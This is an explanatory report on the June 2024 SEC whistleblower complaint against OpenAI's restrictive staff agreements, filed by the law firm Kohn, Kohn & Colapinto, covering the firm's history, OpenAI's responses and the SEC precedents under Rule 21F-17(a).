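# The OpenAI whistleblower complaint to the SEC and the law firm Kohn, Kohn and Colapinto

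## The law firm and how it works for whistleblowers

Kohn, Kohn & Colapinto is a law firm in Washington, DC, that represents whistleblowers, people who report wrongdoing or danger they know of from inside an organisation. In June 2024 it filed a confidential complaint against OpenAI, the maker of ChatGPT, on behalf of one or more insiders. The complaint went to the US Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC), which enforces the laws on selling and trading investments. The complaint alleged that OpenAI's agreements with its staff illegally kept them from reporting to regulators. The firm was then 36 years old, and its founders had fought agreements of this kind from the start.

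A non-disclosure agreement (NDA) forbids a person to reveal specified information, such as a trade secret or the size of a settlement. A non-disparagement clause forbids a person to criticise the company, even when the criticism is true. American companies commonly ask people to sign such terms when they join, leave or settle a dispute, and this is usually legal. A problem arises when the wording is broad enough to cover a report to the government.

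### How a tip becomes an award

The US government pays some whistleblowers for information. The SEC's programme for doing so dates from the Dodd-Frank Act of 2010, and the SEC's *Whistleblower Frequently Asked Questions* (2024) describes its steps. A person with information about a possible violation of securities law submits it on a standard form and signs a declaration under penalty of perjury. Anyone can do this without a lawyer, unless they want to stay anonymous and still qualify for an award. In that case, a lawyer must take the signed form from the client and submit the information. Staff in the Enforcement Division sort the tips and pass the promising ones to investigators. The whistleblower may then hear nothing for a long time, because the SEC generally does not comment on whether it has opened an investigation.

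If the SEC brings a case and obtains an order for more than $1 million in sanctions, it posts a notice on its website, and the whistleblower has 90 days to apply for an award. The commissioners decide who qualifies and set the award at between 10 and 30 per cent of the money collected, so if a company owes $10 million but pays only $4 million, the award is between $400,000 and $1.2 million. A tip that leads to a $900,000 penalty earns no award. Neither does a tip about a danger that breaks no securities law, because the SEC has no power to act on it. This is a serious limit for people at AI companies whose worries are about safety rather than investors.

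Whistleblower lawyers usually work for a contingent fee, a percentage of the award, and receive nothing if there is no award. The client and lawyer set the percentage by private contract. A third is common in American contingent-fee work generally, but clients and lawyers rarely publish their terms.

### The nuclear cases

Stephen Kohn, Michael Kohn and David Colapinto founded the firm in 1988, though its publicity dates its work from 1986. The filing that carried Macktal's sworn statement to the nuclear regulator, apparently in September 1988, is under the name "Kohn & Associates." Stephen Kohn had run a legal clinic on whistleblower protection at the Antioch School of Law and had directed corporate litigation at the Government Accountability Project, a nonprofit that defends whistleblowers. In 1985 he wrote a manual on litigating for environmental and nuclear workers. Nuclear workers were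 natural first clients because the Energy Reorganization Act of 1974 already forbade their employers to punish them for raising safety problems. A worker who thought an employer had done so could complain to the Department of Labor.

Accounts of the firm's rise often start with Howard Nunn, a welder at Duke Power's Catawba nuclear plant, and give the firm too much credit. Nunn had complained to supervisors about the plant's welding and construction. On October 3, 1983, he took his concerns to the Government Accountability Project and the Palmetto Alliance, a group with legal standing in the plant's licensing hearings. Eleven days later, Duke Power removed him from service, citing his eighteenth absence in twelve months. A Labor Department judge recommended a ruling for the company, reasoning that Nunn had not contacted any government body before his removal.

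In *Nunn v. Duke Power Company* (1987), Dennis Whitfield, the deputy secretary of labor, refused to end the case and sent it back for more fact-finding, without finding that Duke Power had retaliated. He held that the law protected complaints to supervisors, and that it would also protect Nunn if he had been about to testify or assist in the licensing hearing. In a footnote, he wrote that he did not hold "mere contact" with either advocacy group in the case to be protected, though some later accounts treat the order as a precedent for workers who take safety concerns to such groups. The order came a year before the firm was founded, and the Government Accountability Project represented Nunn. Kohn's time there may explain why the case came to be counted among the firm's.

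Joseph Macktal's case was one of the firm's. Macktal was an electrician at Comanche Peak, a nuclear plant that Brown & Root was building in Texas, and he had raised safety problems inside the company. In January 1986, the day after he was reprimanded for absences, he wrote to his supervisor that the company was harassing him for raising those problems and that he wished "to be relieved of my duties" until government agencies could resolve the matter. Brown & Root treated this as a resignation and escorted him off the site. Macktal filed a retaliation complaint with the Labor Department, and in November 1986, on the day set for the hearing, the two sides settled for $35,000, of which Macktal received $15,000 and his lawyers $20,000. According to the Fifth Circuit's opinion in *Macktal v. Secretary of Labor* (1991), he later alleged that his lawyers had threatened to drop him and charge him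 $12,000 if he refused to settle.

In return Macktal promised not to appear voluntarily as a witness or party in any proceeding against the Comanche Peak companies, and to take "all reasonable steps" to resist a subpoena. His own lawyers promised not to call him. A U.S. Labor Department board reprinted the wording in *Macktal v. Brown and Root* (2001). People often describe this part of the agreement as a ban on talking to the Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC), the agency that licenses reactors. It was not quite that, but in practice it came close, because the NRC licensed plants after hearings at which people like Macktal might testify.

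Macktal then changed lawyers. The Kohns and Colapinto made the agreement public and asked the NRC and the Labor Department to declare it void. In December 1988 the NRC commissioners wrote that they did "not see a violation of federal law or NRC regulations" (Peterson 1989, *NRC Knew of whistle-Blower Payment*, *Washington Post*). A Senate subcommittee documented a second payment, of $30,000, by another contractor at the same plant. By late April 1989 the NRC had changed its position and was telling plant operators that such agreements were "not acceptable". It prohibited them in its rules the next year.

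The Labor Department took longer. In November 1989 the Secretary of Labor struck out the offending paragraph, approved the rest of the settlement and dismissed the case. That left Macktal free to speak but with no claim against his employer. Stephen Kohn appealed to the Fifth Circuit, the federal appeals court that covers Texas, which ruled that the Secretary could accept or reject a settlement but could not rewrite it without the consent of both sides. The court rejected Macktal's other arguments, including his argument about pressure from his lawyers. The choice went back to the department, and in the U.S. Department of Labor's *Macktal v. Brown & Root* (1993), Robert Reich, who had become Secretary that year, rejected the whole agreement.

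Arguments about restrictive contracts still rely on Reich's reasons. Brown & Root had argued that the paragraph no longer mattered because Macktal had already told the agencies everything he knew, and the company had waived its right to stop him from talking to the NRC. Reich replied that the waiver might not reach other agencies or bind the other companies covered by the settlement. His larger objection was that approval "could give the impression to other whistleblowers" that employers may use such language. Someone reading a contract does not know which clauses a company has waived, so on this view a clause does harm through what it leads people to believe, whether or not anyone ever goes to court over it.

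Macktal himself got little from all this. The U.S. Department of Labor's review board dismissed his retaliation claim in *Macktal v. Brown and Root* (1998). He had not gone to the NRC until after he left, and the Fifth Circuit had interpreted the law, as it stood before Congress amended it in 1992, as not protecting complaints made inside a company. The board also thought any reasonable employer would have taken his note as a resignation. It awarded him lawyers' fees for the dispute over the settlement but reversed itself in 2001, because the statute provided for fees only where the department had found a violation and ordered a remedy. The Fifth Circuit upheld that decision in *Macktal v. Chao* (2002) and called the appeal the last chapter in "a long saga". As of 2001 Macktal had not repaid the $35,000.

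Kohn, Kohn & Colapinto's *Historic Whistleblower Cases* presents Macktal's case as the first whistleblower case banning NDAs. That is doubtful, since Reich's order cites an earlier ruling on such terms, *Polizzi v. Gibbs & Hill*, from July 1989, four months before the department first ruled on Macktal's settlement. The claim that the dispute changed practice across the nuclear industry is better supported. About five months after clearing Macktal's agreement, the NRC condemned all agreements of that kind, at a time when newspapers were covering his case and senators were asking questions. Brown & Root later became KBR, the target of the SEC's first case over restrictive agreements, in 2015.

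### From job disputes to rewards

A firm that depends on retaliation suits can spend more than a decade on one, win the point it cares about and still recover no fees from the other side. Reward programmes can pay far more, as one did for Kohn, Kohn and Colapinto's best-known client.

Bradley Birkenfeld was an American banker at UBS in Switzerland who told US authorities how the bank helped wealthy Americans evade tax. UBS paid $780 million in 2009 to settle the resulting criminal case. Birkenfeld had pleaded guilty in 2008 to conspiring to defraud the United States by helping a client evade tax, and he went to prison on a 40-month sentence. In September 2012 the Internal Revenue Service (IRS), which runs a reward programme separate from the SEC's, awarded him $104 million. The SEC's rules also allow awards to some whistleblowers who took part in the wrongdoing.

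The award led to a fee dispute that gives a rare look at what lawyers charge. Birkenfeld's previous firm, Schertler & Onorato, claimed 12.5 per cent, about $13 million, under a 2007 retainer letter, according to the ABA Journal's *Law Firm Seeks 12.5 Percent Share of Ex-Banker Birkenfeld's $104M IRS Whistleblower*. The Kohn firm replied that a 2008 letter had replaced those terms, and Colapinto wrote that there was no evidence the earlier lawyers had worked on the claim. They answered that they had registered Birkenfeld with the IRS, following the agency's instructions. A federal judge sent the dispute to arbitration and ordered the Kohn firm to set aside the contested money. The Kohn firm did not disclose its own expected fee.

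Howard Wilkinson, a manager at Danske Bank, reported suspicious money passing through the bank's branch in Estonia. He raised it internally first. When he resigned, he too signed a restrictive NDA, as a condition of his severance pay. The firm says $230 billion was laundered and credits the case with recovering $2 billion, which matches what Danske agreed to pay when it pleaded guilty in the United States in December 2022. The firm's case list shows no award to Wilkinson.

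That list also describes Birkenfeld's $104 million as the largest whistleblower reward in history, but other entries on it give $112.6 million, $125 million and $135 million. Some of those are probably totals of several awards, and outsiders cannot check the $135 million case because the firm withholds the details to protect its client. Birkenfeld's award is not the largest in any case, since the SEC announced an award of nearly $279 million to a single whistleblower in May 2023. It is still the firm's largest award with solid outside confirmation.

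Regulators other than the SEC have since acted against restrictive contracts. In June 2024, the same month as the OpenAI complaint, the Commodity Futures Trading Commission (CFTC), which polices futures and commodities markets, ordered the trading company Trafigura to pay $55 million. Most of the case concerned misuse of inside information and manipulation of a fuel-oil benchmark. But the CFTC also found that Trafigura's employment and separation agreements had NDAs with no exception for talking to regulators. It had never brought a charge of that kind before.

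### The people and the National Whistleblower Center

The three partners founded a nonprofit, the National Whistleblower Center (NWC), in the same year as the firm. The NWC lobbies for whistleblower laws, helps whistleblowers find legal assistance and runs public campaigns, including a recent one for AI workers. Stephen Kohn chairs its board, and Colapinto has served as its general counsel. The firm represents the NWC without charge in court cases that may set precedents, and has written the NWC's submissions on the IRS's reward rules. The two organisations are legally separate but take very similar positions on policy.

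The NWC has itself asked a departing employee to agree to a confidentiality clause. In 2012 it laid off its director of advocacy, Lindsey Williams, who had tried to unionize the staff. Williams turned down a severance package because of the clause, took the case to the National Labor Relations Board, and later settled.

The firm remains small. Its best-known recruit is Allison Herren Lee, an SEC commissioner from 2019 to 2022 and acting chair for three months in early 2021. Kohn, Kohn & Colapinto (2023) announced on March 8 that she was joining as "of counsel", a title for a lawyer who is neither a partner nor an ordinary employee. According to Bloomberg Law's *Ex-SEC Commissioner, ESG Advocate, Joins Whistleblower Firm* (2023), an ethics rule kept her out of SEC cases until that July, and she said she hoped to bring in whistleblowers on climate and related subjects. The firm's profile, Kohn,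 Kohn & Colapinto's *Allison Herren Lee*, lists her as co-chair of its SEC and CFTC practice. Silicon Flatirons' *Allison Herren Lee*, a biography from a technology-policy centre at the University of Colorado, lists her affiliation as New York University's law school. She could hold both posts, and neither biography is dated, so it is uncertain whether she still practises at the firm. She served on the commission with Gary Gensler, the chair to whom Kohn wrote about OpenAI in July 2024.

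### What the firm stands to gain

The firm earns money from whistleblower awards, and its partners lobby for laws that create these awards and so expand its pool of possible clients. They pressed the SEC while it was writing the Dodd-Frank rules, arguing among other things that people who took part in a fraud without planning it should be eligible for awards.

The legal scholar Alexander Platt criticized the whistleblower bar more broadly in *The Whistleblower Industrial Complex* (2023). He argued that the SEC, which receives far more tips than it can investigate, in effect leaves much of the sorting to private lawyers, with little public oversight. The rule on anonymous tips adds to their influence, because an employee who wants both anonymity and an award must first persuade a lawyer to take the case. Lawyers on contingent fees will naturally prefer cases likely to end in large penalties.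 Hiring a former commissioner may help a firm judge which tips the SEC will want, but it also invites the suspicion that clients are paying partly for access.

The firm defends itself by pointing to decades of cases, many of them over lost jobs rather than rewards, and some taken without pay. A contingent fee also helps employees because it moves the financial risk to the lawyer, and few employees can afford hourly fees for a case against their employer that may run for years. The lawyer is paid only if the government agrees that someone broke the law, so weak tips earn nothing, and the SEC can bar people who submit three or more frivolous ones.

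Kohn's statements about how well reward programmes work are therefore best read as those of an interested party. There is less reason to discount his view of restrictive contracts, because he and his partners took up Macktal's settlement in 1988, twenty-two years before Dodd-Frank, when the SEC offered no award for exposing such a clause.

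## How the OpenAI complaint was made and what followed

### The exit agreement and Daniel Kokotajlo

OpenAI's exit agreement, the contract it asked departing employees to sign, became public on May 17, 2024. Two leaders of the company's safety research, Ilya Sutskever and Jan Leike, had resigned that week, and former colleagues were saying little. Kelsey Piper, a Vox journalist who had seen the agreement, thought it explained their silence. *ChatGPT can talk, but OpenAI employees sure can't* (Piper, 2024) reported that the agreement barred people from criticising OpenAI for the rest of their lives and from acknowledging that the nondisclosure agreement existed. Anyone who refused to sign or broke the terms could lose all their vested equity.

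Employers often pay departing employees extra to stay silent, as Danske Bank did with Howard Wilkinson's severance pay. OpenAI's agreement instead put employees' vested equity at risk. Vested equity is a stake in the company that an employee has already earned, and at a start-up it can be worth far more than the salary.

Daniel Kokotajlo refused to sign. He had joined OpenAI in 2022 as a governance researcher to forecast AI progress. He came to believe there was a 70 per cent chance that advanced AI would destroy or catastrophically harm humanity, and in 2023 he urged Sam Altman, the chief executive, to "pivot to safety". Kokotajlo says Altman agreed but little changed. He quit in April 2024. A New York Times story carried by the NZ Herald values his vested equity at about $1.7 million, most of what he owned, while a TIME profile puts it at about $2 million.

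Kokotajlo may not have lost the money. Piper first wrote that he had had to surrender his vested equity, but six days later OpenAI told former employees that it had not cancelled anyone's vested equity and would not do so, whether or not they had signed. If OpenAI kept its word, he kept the equity he had risked. He and his wife had also wanted to know whether they were "actually legally in the clear", he recalled in remarks that the Kohn firm (KKC) later published in *The Urgent Case for the AI Whistleblower Protections*.

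OpenAI retreated within a week. A spokesperson told Piper that the company had never cancelled vested equity and would not do so if people declined to sign. People close to the company told her they understood this to be a change of policy. When she asked the spokesperson whether it was, the spokesperson replied, "This statement reflects reality." On May 18 Altman acknowledged that the exit documents had contained a provision on cancelling equity, writing "i did not know this was happening and i should have" in a post reproduced in Pixel Envy's *OpenAI Documents Reveal Punitive Tactics Toward Former Employees*. Four days later Vox obtained leaked documents, and Gizmodo reported that Altman and other senior executives had signed them. Altman may not have read the clause, but his signature makes his ignorance harder to believe.

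On May 23 OpenAI released most former employees from their non-disparagement promises and said it would drop the language from future exit paperwork, according to Bloomberg News' *OpenAI Releases Former Staffers From Non-Disparagement Clauses* (2024). It made an exception for mutual promises, where OpenAI had also agreed not to criticise the employee. Jason Kwon, the chief strategy officer, apologised for the distress caused. These changes dealt with public criticism and equity, but left open whether OpenAI's other contracts let staff take confidential information to a regulator, which became the subject of the complaint.

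### The Right to Warn letter

On June 4, 2024, thirteen people published an open letter, *A Right to Warn about Advanced Artificial Intelligence*. Eleven were current or former employees of OpenAI, and two of Google DeepMind. Kokotajlo helped organise the letter. Six signers, four of them still at OpenAI, withheld their names. The computer scientists Yoshua Bengio, Geoffrey Hinton and Stuart Russell endorsed the letter.

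The signers wanted AI companies to stop using agreements that ban criticism about risks, and to stop threatening vested equity to prevent such criticism. They asked for an anonymous channel through which staff could reach the company's board, regulators and an independent expert body. They also wanted companies to accept open criticism as long as it did not expose trade secrets. Finally, they asked companies not to retaliate against anyone who published confidential information about risks after other channels had failed. They argued that ordinary whistleblower protections were not enough, because these focus on illegal activity and many of the risks that worried them were not yet regulated.

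The complaint that Kohn's firm filed the same month asked a regulator to enforce an existing rule, while the open letter's signers asked companies for new promises. The complaint therefore had legal force that the letter lacked, but only for reports to the government about possible violations of securities law. The legal scholar Lawrence Lessig represented the signers without pay. It is not publicly known whether any of them was also a client of Kohn's.

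### The complaint and the July 1 letter

Kohn's firm filed the OpenAI insiders' complaint with the SEC in June 2024, but it has not given the day. Kohn sent a follow-up letter in July, and the press found out about the complaint that month. Reports that date the complaint itself to July are wrong.

According to *Statement of Stephen M. Kohn*, one or more whistleblowers asked the firm whether OpenAI's NDAs were legal. The firm concluded that they clearly violated the Dodd-Frank Act and filed the complaint on behalf of "one or more employees or former employees". It asked the SEC to investigate the agreements and any underlying misconduct that they might have frightened staff out of reporting. Public discussion has been almost entirely about the agreements, and outsiders do not know whether the complaint describes any specific underlying misconduct.

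On July 1 Kohn sent Gary Gensler, the SEC's chair, a seven-page letter pressing for an immediate investigation. The letter also went to Congress. The Washington Post's *OpenAI illegally stopped staff from sharing dangers, whistleblowers say* (2024) broke the story on July 13, after the paper obtained the letter from the office of Senator Chuck Grassley, an Iowa Republican. Grassley's office told the Associated Press that legally protected whistleblowers had provided the letter, according to ABC News' *OpenAI whistleblowers ask SEC to investigate the company's non-disclosure agreements with employees*. There is no sign that anyone at the SEC leaked it.

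The firm added to the confusion with a press release the same day headlined *Leaked SEC Whistleblower Complaint Challenges OpenAI on Illegal Non-Disclosure Agreements* (2024), in which it also said that the details of the complaint had to stay confidential. Only the letter had become public, and the firm released it together with Kohn's statement. The complaint, the OpenAI agreements attached to it as exhibits, and the clients' names remain secret.

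The number of clients is unknown, but there was probably more than one. Although Kohn referred only to "one or more", the Post quoted "one of the whistleblowers", and KKC later wrote that it had represented several, who had either broken their agreements or given up vested equity to speak freely.

The secrecy of the exhibits matters more for judging the complaint, because readers can't check Kohn's summary of the clauses against the clauses themselves, though they can compare it with the SEC's past cases. Vox had described an exit agreement, but Kohn's allegations also covered contracts that people signed to get a job at OpenAI.

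### What Kohn asked for

In the letter Kohn alleged four kinds of violation of the SEC's Rule 21F-17(a), which forbids anyone to impede a person from telling SEC staff about a possible securities violation. He wanted the SEC to do four things:

- require OpenAI to hand over every contract containing an NDA for inspection, including its agreements with investors;
- require OpenAI to notify all past and current employees of its violations, and of their right to report to the SEC confidentially and anonymously;
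- fine OpenAI for each improper agreement, to the extent the agency thought appropriate, as ThePrint reported;
- direct OpenAI to correct the culture of secrecy that its past practices had created.

The notice would have helped former employees most, because a company can change its standard contract while hundreds of people who signed the old one still think it binds them. Robert Reich had worried about a similar effect when he rejected Joseph Macktal's settlement in 1993. The fines are hard to estimate because nobody outside OpenAI and the SEC knows how many agreements there were. The fourth request is the vaguest, and Kohn proposed no test for deciding when a company's culture has been corrected.

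Anticipating the reply that OpenAI was already fixing its contracts, he argued that the SEC should still act to send a message to other AI companies, "not as an attack on OpenAI". In his public statement, he said, "This is not about halting or destroying the development of AI". He said the aim was to make sure the technology was safe, and that this required openness and honest debate.

Kohn also relied on President Biden's October 2023 executive order on AI, which he read as requiring the SEC to enforce existing law in the AI sector. President Trump revoked the order in January 2025. This removed a reason for urgency but did not affect the legal claim, because Rule 21F-17(a) does not depend on the order.

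### OpenAI's answers to the press and the Senate

Hannah Wong, an OpenAI spokesperson, told the Post in July that the company's whistleblower policy protected employees' rights to make "protected disclosures", and that it had already removed non-disparagement terms from its departure process. This addressed only part of the allegation. Kohn had also alleged that OpenAI's contracts required employees to get the company's consent before giving confidential information to the government, a requirement that could remain after the non-disparagement terms were removed.

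Five senators, led by Brian Schatz of Hawaii, wrote to Altman on July 22. Most of their questions were about safety testing and cybersecurity, but they also asked OpenAI to commit not to enforce non-disparagement agreements and to remove any other terms that could penalise employees for raising concerns. Kohn thought this "not sufficient" to undo the effect of the old contracts, according to Whistleblower Network News' *Following Whistleblower Disclosure, Senators Demand Answers from OpenAI* (2024). He wanted to know what OpenAI was doing to become "an organization that welcomes oversight".

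Kwon answered the five senators on July 31. NDTV (2024) reported that he pledged OpenAI would not enforce the non-disparagement agreements, again except for mutual ones. The senators had also raised a subtler penalty: letting former employees keep their equity but excluding them from the occasions when staff can sell it. Shares in a private company are worth little to someone who cannot sell them. Kwon repeated that OpenAI would not cancel vested equity, but this did not settle whether former employees could be kept from selling it.

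Grassley pursued the contracts separately. On July 19 and July 29, his staff asked OpenAI for records. In a letter to Altman dated August 1, Grassley (2024) asked whether OpenAI had removed the restrictive provisions from its agreements, and requested copies if it had. He also asked how many times since the start of 2023 employees had sought the company's permission to disclose information to federal authorities, and whether it had agreed. Finally, he asked how many SEC investigations OpenAI had faced in that period, on what grounds and with what results. He set a deadline of August 15 for the answers.

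The second question was well chosen because, if OpenAI's contracts did require consent, the company might have a record of the requests and its replies. A record of refusals would have been damaging. An answer of "none" would have been harder to interpret, since it could mean that nobody had anything to report, that nobody dared to ask, or that people had gone to the government without asking.

OpenAI responded publicly the same day. Its spokesperson Liz Bourgeois said the whistleblower policy protected the right to raise issues with "any national, federal, state, or local government agency", and that the company had updated its documents after voiding the non-disparagement provisions in May. Altman wrote on X that OpenAI had also voided the provisions allowing it to cancel vested equity, a right he said it had never used. But a spokesperson for Grassley said OpenAI had not yet provided the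 agreements his staff wanted, according to a Washington Post story in the Press Herald (2024). No written answer from OpenAI to Grassley's three questions has become public. Bourgeois's statement comes closest to answering the first, but it can't be verified without the documents.

Her assurance covered government agencies, but a later dispute involved an outside AI safety group. Around October 1, 2026, OpenAI fired three safety researchers, Jasmine Wang, Tomek Korbak and Mikita Balesni, over information they had allegedly shared with the group. OpenAI said they had broken its rules on sensitive information. The researchers say they gave no confidential information to anyone outside the company. *OpenAI whistleblowers and ‘a slew of cybersecurity incidents’* (Constantin, 2026) reports that on October 29 twenty House Democrats asked Altman to promise not to fire whistleblowers who share safety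 information. *OpenAI's safety firings raise awkward questions* (Nolan, 2026) quotes the policy researcher Charlie Bullock, who said that existing law protects whistleblowers in California when they go to the government or report inside the company, but not when they go to private groups or the press. Even if the SEC had granted everything Kohn asked for in 2024, disclosures to a private safety group would still not have been protected.

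### What the SEC did

Kohn told the Post in July 2024 that the SEC had responded to the complaint. The Post did not describe the response, which could have been anything from an acknowledgement of receipt to a call from an investigator. The SEC would not confirm that it had received a complaint. A representative told Business Insider that the agency does not comment on the "existence or nonexistence" of such submissions (*Read the letter OpenAI whistleblowers sent to the SEC calling for action*, 2024).

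As of December 2026, the SEC has announced no charge, settlement or fine against OpenAI over its agreements with staff. KKC later wrote about the complaint to promote a 2025 bill to protect AI whistleblowers, but mentioned no outcome. The firm advertises its victories, so it would very probably have mentioned a sanction against OpenAI. The SEC may still have investigated, but it usually does not comment on such matters, so nobody outside the agency can tell whether it set the complaint aside early, looked into it and dropped it, or still has it open.

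A change of leadership at the SEC probably reduced the chances of a case. Gensler left in January 2025, about seven months after the complaint arrived, which is not long for an SEC investigation. A review of the year by the law firm Gibson Dunn (2026) quoted a description of the second half of the SEC's 2025 fiscal year, under the new chair Paul Atkins, as "an unprecedented decline in enforcement activity". This is evidence about SEC enforcement in general, not directly about OpenAI.

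The SEC did investigate OpenAI over something else. After the company's board fired Altman in November 2023, saying he had not been "consistently candid", the agency began looking into whether OpenAI's investors had been misled. It sent the company a subpoena that December, according to a Wall Street Journal report summarised in ABI's *SEC Investigating Whether OpenAI Investors Were Misled*. Kohn's firm filed its complaint six months later, so the complaint cannot have prompted the inquiry. In May 2026, a group of state attorneys general asked the SEC to examine OpenAI's planned share listing for conflicts of interest and dealings by its executives, as described in Bloomberg Government's *State Legal Leaders Seek SEC Probe of OpenAI’s Public Offering*. That request should not be counted as a result of the complaint either.

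OpenAI's listing may eventually reveal some information, because a company that sells shares to the public must disclose significant legal proceedings, including any it knows the government is planning. Fortune (2026) reported that OpenAI submitted a draft of its listing documents to the SEC in June 2026, but the submission was confidential.

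## The legal case against OpenAI's agreements

Kohn alleged four violations in the July 1 letter and cited SEC orders against other companies for each one. Most of the orders support him, but one is barely relevant to the point he cited it for.

### What Rule 21F-17(a) forbids

The SEC adopted Rule 21F-17(a) in 2011 to carry out the Dodd-Frank Act. Under eCFR's *Staff communications with individuals reporting possible securities law violations*, "no person may take any action to impede an individual" from communicating directly with SEC staff about a possible securities law violation. This includes enforcing or threatening to enforce a confidentiality agreement, with an exception only for certain information about a lawyer's representation of a client.

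In securities law, a "person" can be a company, and the rule has no exemption for companies whose shares do not trade on an exchange. It protects any "individual", which includes customers and investors as well as employees. It covers possible violations, so an employee has the right to contact the SEC about a suspected violation even if the suspicion turns out to be wrong.

A contract can break the rule even if nobody has enforced it, because the SEC treats using the clause as the violation. An employee who reads that she needs the company's permission to talk may never call the SEC, and then the company has nothing to enforce. Robert Reich had reasoned similarly about Joseph Macktal's settlement. According to Arnold & Porter's *SEC Sweeps Up More Companies Over Whistleblower-Impeding Language*, the SEC fined two companies in September 2023 while acknowledging that it knew of no former employee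 whom the wording had stopped from contacting the agency.

No court has ruled on this reading. Every company charged over such wording has settled, according to lawyers writing for Regulatory Oversight (2026), and a footnote in the SEC's settlement orders says the findings don't bind anyone else. The lawyer Keith Paul Bishop, in *SEC Settles More Rule 21F-17(a) Cases, But Has It Exceeded Its Authority?*, called the rule "outrageously broad". A company that contested a charge could argue that a clause didn't impede anyone if it was never invoked, or that a contract that doesn't mention regulators leaves the right to report intact. Kohn's firm considered the violation clear, but the safer conclusion is that OpenAI's agreements, if he described them accurately, resemble ones for which the SEC has penalized companies before.

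### Harry Barko and the KBR case

The SEC's first case over restrictive wording began with one of the firm's clients. Harry Barko had administered contracts in Iraq for KBR, a military contractor then owned by Halliburton. In 2005 he sued both companies for inflating the cost of services to military bases, according to the Washington Post's *SEC has opened investigation into KBR, whistleblower's lawyer says*. His allegations concerned laundries on at least three bases, according to the National Whistleblower Center's *Harry Barko*. He sued under the False Claims Act, which lets private people sue over fraud against the government.

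During the lawsuit, Barko learned that witnesses in KBR's internal investigations had to sign a confidentiality statement. Kohn's firm sent the SEC a complaint about the statement on February 19, 2014. Whistleblower Network News (2015) credited that complaint with triggering the SEC's investigation. The SEC's announcement doesn't credit anyone, but the timing is consistent with that account.

The SEC's *In the Matter of KBR, Inc* (2015) quotes a KBR form in which witnesses acknowledged, at the start of an interview, that they could not discuss the interview or its subject "without the prior authorization of the Law Department". They also acknowledged that they could lose their jobs for unauthorized disclosure. KBR wrote the form before the rule existed and kept using it afterwards. The SEC knew of no employee whom the form had stopped from contacting it, and of no attempt by KBR to enforce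 the form. It still found a violation, because an employee who wanted to report a fraud discussed in the interview would have had to ask the company's lawyers first.

KBR (2015) replied that it had only meant to keep its internal investigations confidential. That is a legitimate aim, and the settlement allowed KBR to pursue it. The company kept the form but added a paragraph saying that employees could report possible violations to any government agency without asking permission or telling KBR.

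KBR paid a $130,000 penalty. It also agreed to make reasonable efforts to contact US employees who had signed the statement since August 21, 2011, and to send them the SEC's order with a note that they did not need the company's permission to talk to the government. Kohn's request that OpenAI notify its past and current staff follows this model. He also used the case to answer the argument that OpenAI was already correcting its contracts, since KBR was penalized despite correcting its own.

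Barko gained little money from this. The penalty was well below the $1 million needed for an award, and he lost the fraud suit. A court then ordered him to pay more than $58,000 of the other side's costs for handling electronic documents, but an appeals court reversed the order in March 2020.

### How well the precedents fit

Kohn's weakest citation concerns non-disparagement. He alleged that OpenAI's non-disparagement clauses made no exception for telling the SEC about securities violations, and cited the SEC's order against Brink's, a company that transports cash. But that order, *In the Matter of The Brink's Company* (2022), is about confidential information and never mentions disparagement. Kohn, Kohn & Colapinto's *SEC Takes First Rule 21F-17(a) Action Against Private Company* (2023) had listed Brink's among the cases about prior consent.

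A better precedent is NeuStar, a technology company that paid $180,000 in 2016. According to the SEC's *Company Violated Rule Aimed at Protecting Potential Whistleblowers* (2016), at least 246 departing employees had signed a non-disparagement clause, and anyone who broke it could lose all but $100 of their severance pay. This resembles OpenAI's threat to vested equity. The SEC found that the agreements had impeded at least one former employee, which makes the case unusual. NeuStar's clause expressly covered communications with the SEC, as WilmerHale's *SEC Settles Two More Whistleblower Protection Cases* (2017) explains, whereas Kohn alleged only that OpenAI had failed to make an exception for them. This difference helps OpenAI, but it may not matter much to the SEC, because KBR's form did not mention the agency either.

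The allegation that OpenAI required its consent before staff gave confidential information to federal authorities is stronger. KBR's form had the same defect, though it covered only internal interviews. The agreement in the Brink's case, which Kohn also cited here, was closer to an ordinary employment contract. From 2015 to 2019, Brink's hired 2,000 to 3,000 people a year in the United States, and nearly all had to promise not to reveal confidential information to any third party without an executive's written permission. The definition of confidential information included financial records, which whistleblowers often need as evidence.

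Two days after the KBR order, a partner at one of Brink's outside law firms emailed the company's lawyers a memo recommending an exception for whistleblowers. A week later, Brink's changed its contract to add $75,000 in damages, plus legal fees, for anyone who broke it. The SEC concluded that employees had to choose between revealing themselves to the company as whistleblowers and risking those damages and fees. Brink's paid $400,000. At OpenAI, Daniel Kokotajlo's equity at risk was worth more than twenty times the $75,000.

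OpenAI replied that its whistleblower policy protects reports to the government, but such a policy might not make up for a contract that required consent. The separation agreements of CBRE, a property company, allowed employees to file charges with the SEC but also made departing employees state that they had not already filed a complaint with any agency. The SEC read the two provisions together, found that the permission applied only to future complaints, and fined CBRE $375,000, as Arnold & Porter explain.

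Kohn also objected to secrecy about the agreements themselves. He argued that a contract that breaks the rule is evidence of a securities violation, so a promise to hide its terms stops the signer from reporting that violation. *Non-Disparagement Canaries for OpenAI* quotes a clause in the company's exit agreement requiring employees to keep its terms secret "now and forever".

For this he cited the SEC's case against J.P. Morgan Securities. Between 2020 and 2023 the firm asked retail clients to sign a confidentiality agreement when it gave them a credit or settlement of more than $1,000. The agreement required clients to keep the settlement, the facts behind it and the account confidential. They could answer the SEC's questions but could not contact the agency themselves, according to the SEC's *J.P. Morgan to Pay $18 Million for Violating Whistleblower Protection Rule* (2024). Debevoise's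 *SEC Brings Whistleblower Action Over Retail Client Agreements* (2024) describes the case as the first of its kind over a firm's standard settlements with retail investors instead of employees.

The order supports Kohn's argument that secrecy about a contract can break the rule, but the facts match less closely. J.P. Morgan's clients had to hide the dispute that led to the payment, and that dispute might itself have involved misconduct toward investors. The sentence quoted from OpenAI's agreement covers only the agreement's terms and the amount of any settlement, so Kohn's argument depends on showing that those terms were illegal for some other reason.

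Kohn alleged that OpenAI made employees give up the awards Congress had offered for reporting, an allegation with many close precedents. In 2013, BlueLinx, a building-products distributor, made severance pay conditional on waiving any money from a complaint to the SEC. It paid $265,000, according to the SEC's *Company Paying Penalty for Violating Key Whistleblower Protection Rule* (2016). Its agreements also required departing employees to notify the legal department before disclosing financial or business information to outsiders, according to the lawyer Cydney Posner. Health Net, an insurer, paid $340,000 six days after BlueLinx did. The SEC's *Company Punished for Severance Agreements That Removed Financial Incentives for Whistleblowing* (2016) says that Health Net removed the language naming the SEC in 2013 but left a general waiver in place until 2015.

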